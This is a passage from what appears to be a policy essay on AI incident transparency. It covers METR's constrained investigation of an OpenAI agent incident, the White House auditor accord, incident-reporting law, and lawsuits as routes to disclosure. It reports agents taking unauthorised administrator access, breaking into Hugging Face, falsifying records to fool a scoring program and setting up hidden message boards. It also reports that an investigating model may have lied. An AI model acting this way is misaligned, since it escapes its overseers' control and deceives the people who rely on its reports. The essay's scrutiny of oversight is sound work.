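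The dates also excluded what may have been the most serious part of the incident. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's report, quoted by Platformer. No outside investigator appears to have examined those six days. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. METR thought some of those guardrails would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it could not test this.

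The investigators had far more text than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found the model unreliable and sometimes too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI could also remove anything from the public version that was not already public, except a broad description of the scope and terms. It cut some details of how the main model was trained and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR kept the right to say whether anything important was missing, and it stated that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

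That statement deserves considerable trust, because making it falsely would damage METR's reputation. But METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its wording. US air-crash investigators do not need an airline's permission to start work or to publish. Until AI investigators have similar powers, a company can respond to a harsh report by not inviting them back.

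### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that could make outside checks routine. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

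The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They set no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the published deadlines covers releasing the results, so a company could hire an auditor on time without publishing anything.

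Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable because each company may choose and pay its own auditor, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 are a discouraging precedent. Some called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing.

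The accord could still be useful if the auditors' contracts avoid the weaknesses of METR's arrangement. Auditors need to be able to choose their own questions and dates, and to publish their conclusions without the company's approval. The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Incident reports required by law

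OpenAI seems to have been more forthcoming where the law required disclosure. After the wiki story broke, Representative Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI was refusing to tell members of Congress about other incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Sam Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

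California's SB 53 also requires incident reports, but its definition of a critical safety incident may exclude most of the incidents in the table. Because nobody appears to have died or been injured in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did falsify records, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. A company's lawyers could argue that no report was due.

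A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, even if no one is hurt. It would cover most of the incidents in the table and be much easier to apply than a test of catastrophic risk.

Reports also have to reach people who can learn from them. SB 53 guarantees the public only anonymised annual summaries. The AI Incident Database has a public entry on the wiki case, *Incident 1668*, which links to the researchers' evidence and records OpenAI's objection to the word "hacking". But the database's editors can list only what someone has already made public. METR wants companies to log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

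### What courts can bring out

A court can order people to testify and companies to hand over documents, and a non-disparagement clause is no defence against such an order. Ilya Sutskever was apparently still bound by such a clause after OpenAI released other former employees from theirs in 2024, but in October 2025 he gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He testified about a 52-page memo he had sent to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, in which he accused Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

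The public got this sworn account about two years after he wrote the memo, and it revealed nothing about how dangerous any model was. Lawyers can normally demand only evidence relevant to their claims, and Musk sued mainly over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins.

California's suit could uncover much more of the evidence about danger. On 16 November 2026 the state accused OpenAI of endangering the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The state's lawyers could ask for test results, the e-mails in which two employees warned executives about security, and the records of 13–19 July that METR did not examine. The case is too new to have produced such documents. A judge may seal those that contain trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case before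 the rest come out. California could make publication a condition of settling, though, as the states did with the tobacco companies in 1998.

As part of its preparations to sell shares, and without a court order, Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the complaint against the five companies. The admission is striking but too general for other scientists to test.

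### Where these routes depend on staff

When models misbehave on the open internet, employees' silence is probably not the main limit on what the public learns. Evidence from other routes is also better in some ways. Anyone can read the wiki's pages, METR's figures come from records rather than one person's memory, and nobody had to give up a career or $2 million in equity to produce either.

Evaluators depend on employees much more than outside researchers do. The nine people METR interviewed explained how OpenAI had assembled the data, and several added that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period METR was allowed to study. Five weeks after METR published, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its contact for the investigation, which may make employees more cautious in future interviews.

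Sometimes an evaluator also has to take the company's word. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, its confidence in the results depended partly on the company's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An outsider may be unable to spot a false answer that an engineer who worked on the model might notice at once. Anthropic makes some use of this kind of knowledge. In a risk report on its Mythos model, Anthropic says that it shows redacted passages to its technical staff and some outside reviewers and asks whether the redactions are appropriate. The staff's comments are useful only if the staff feel free to object.

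More direct access would reduce this dependence, because evaluators could search the logs themselves and would not need an employee to choose the data. Altman said in September that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", as Koch and two co-authors noted. Even with that access, evaluators could miss a decision that executives made in a meeting and never wrote down.

A missing incident report is especially hard to find from outside. Suppose a company leaves two incidents out of its log, each visible in a single test run, and an auditor examines a random 10% of all runs. The auditor would have an 81% chance of missing both. An employee who worked on either test could tell the auditor where to look. California law would protect that employee for telling the state that a legally required report was missing, but not for telling the auditor. The companies now hiring auditors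 under the White House accord could close that gap themselves by stating in each contract that any employee may speak to the auditor in private and that the company will not punish anyone for doing so.
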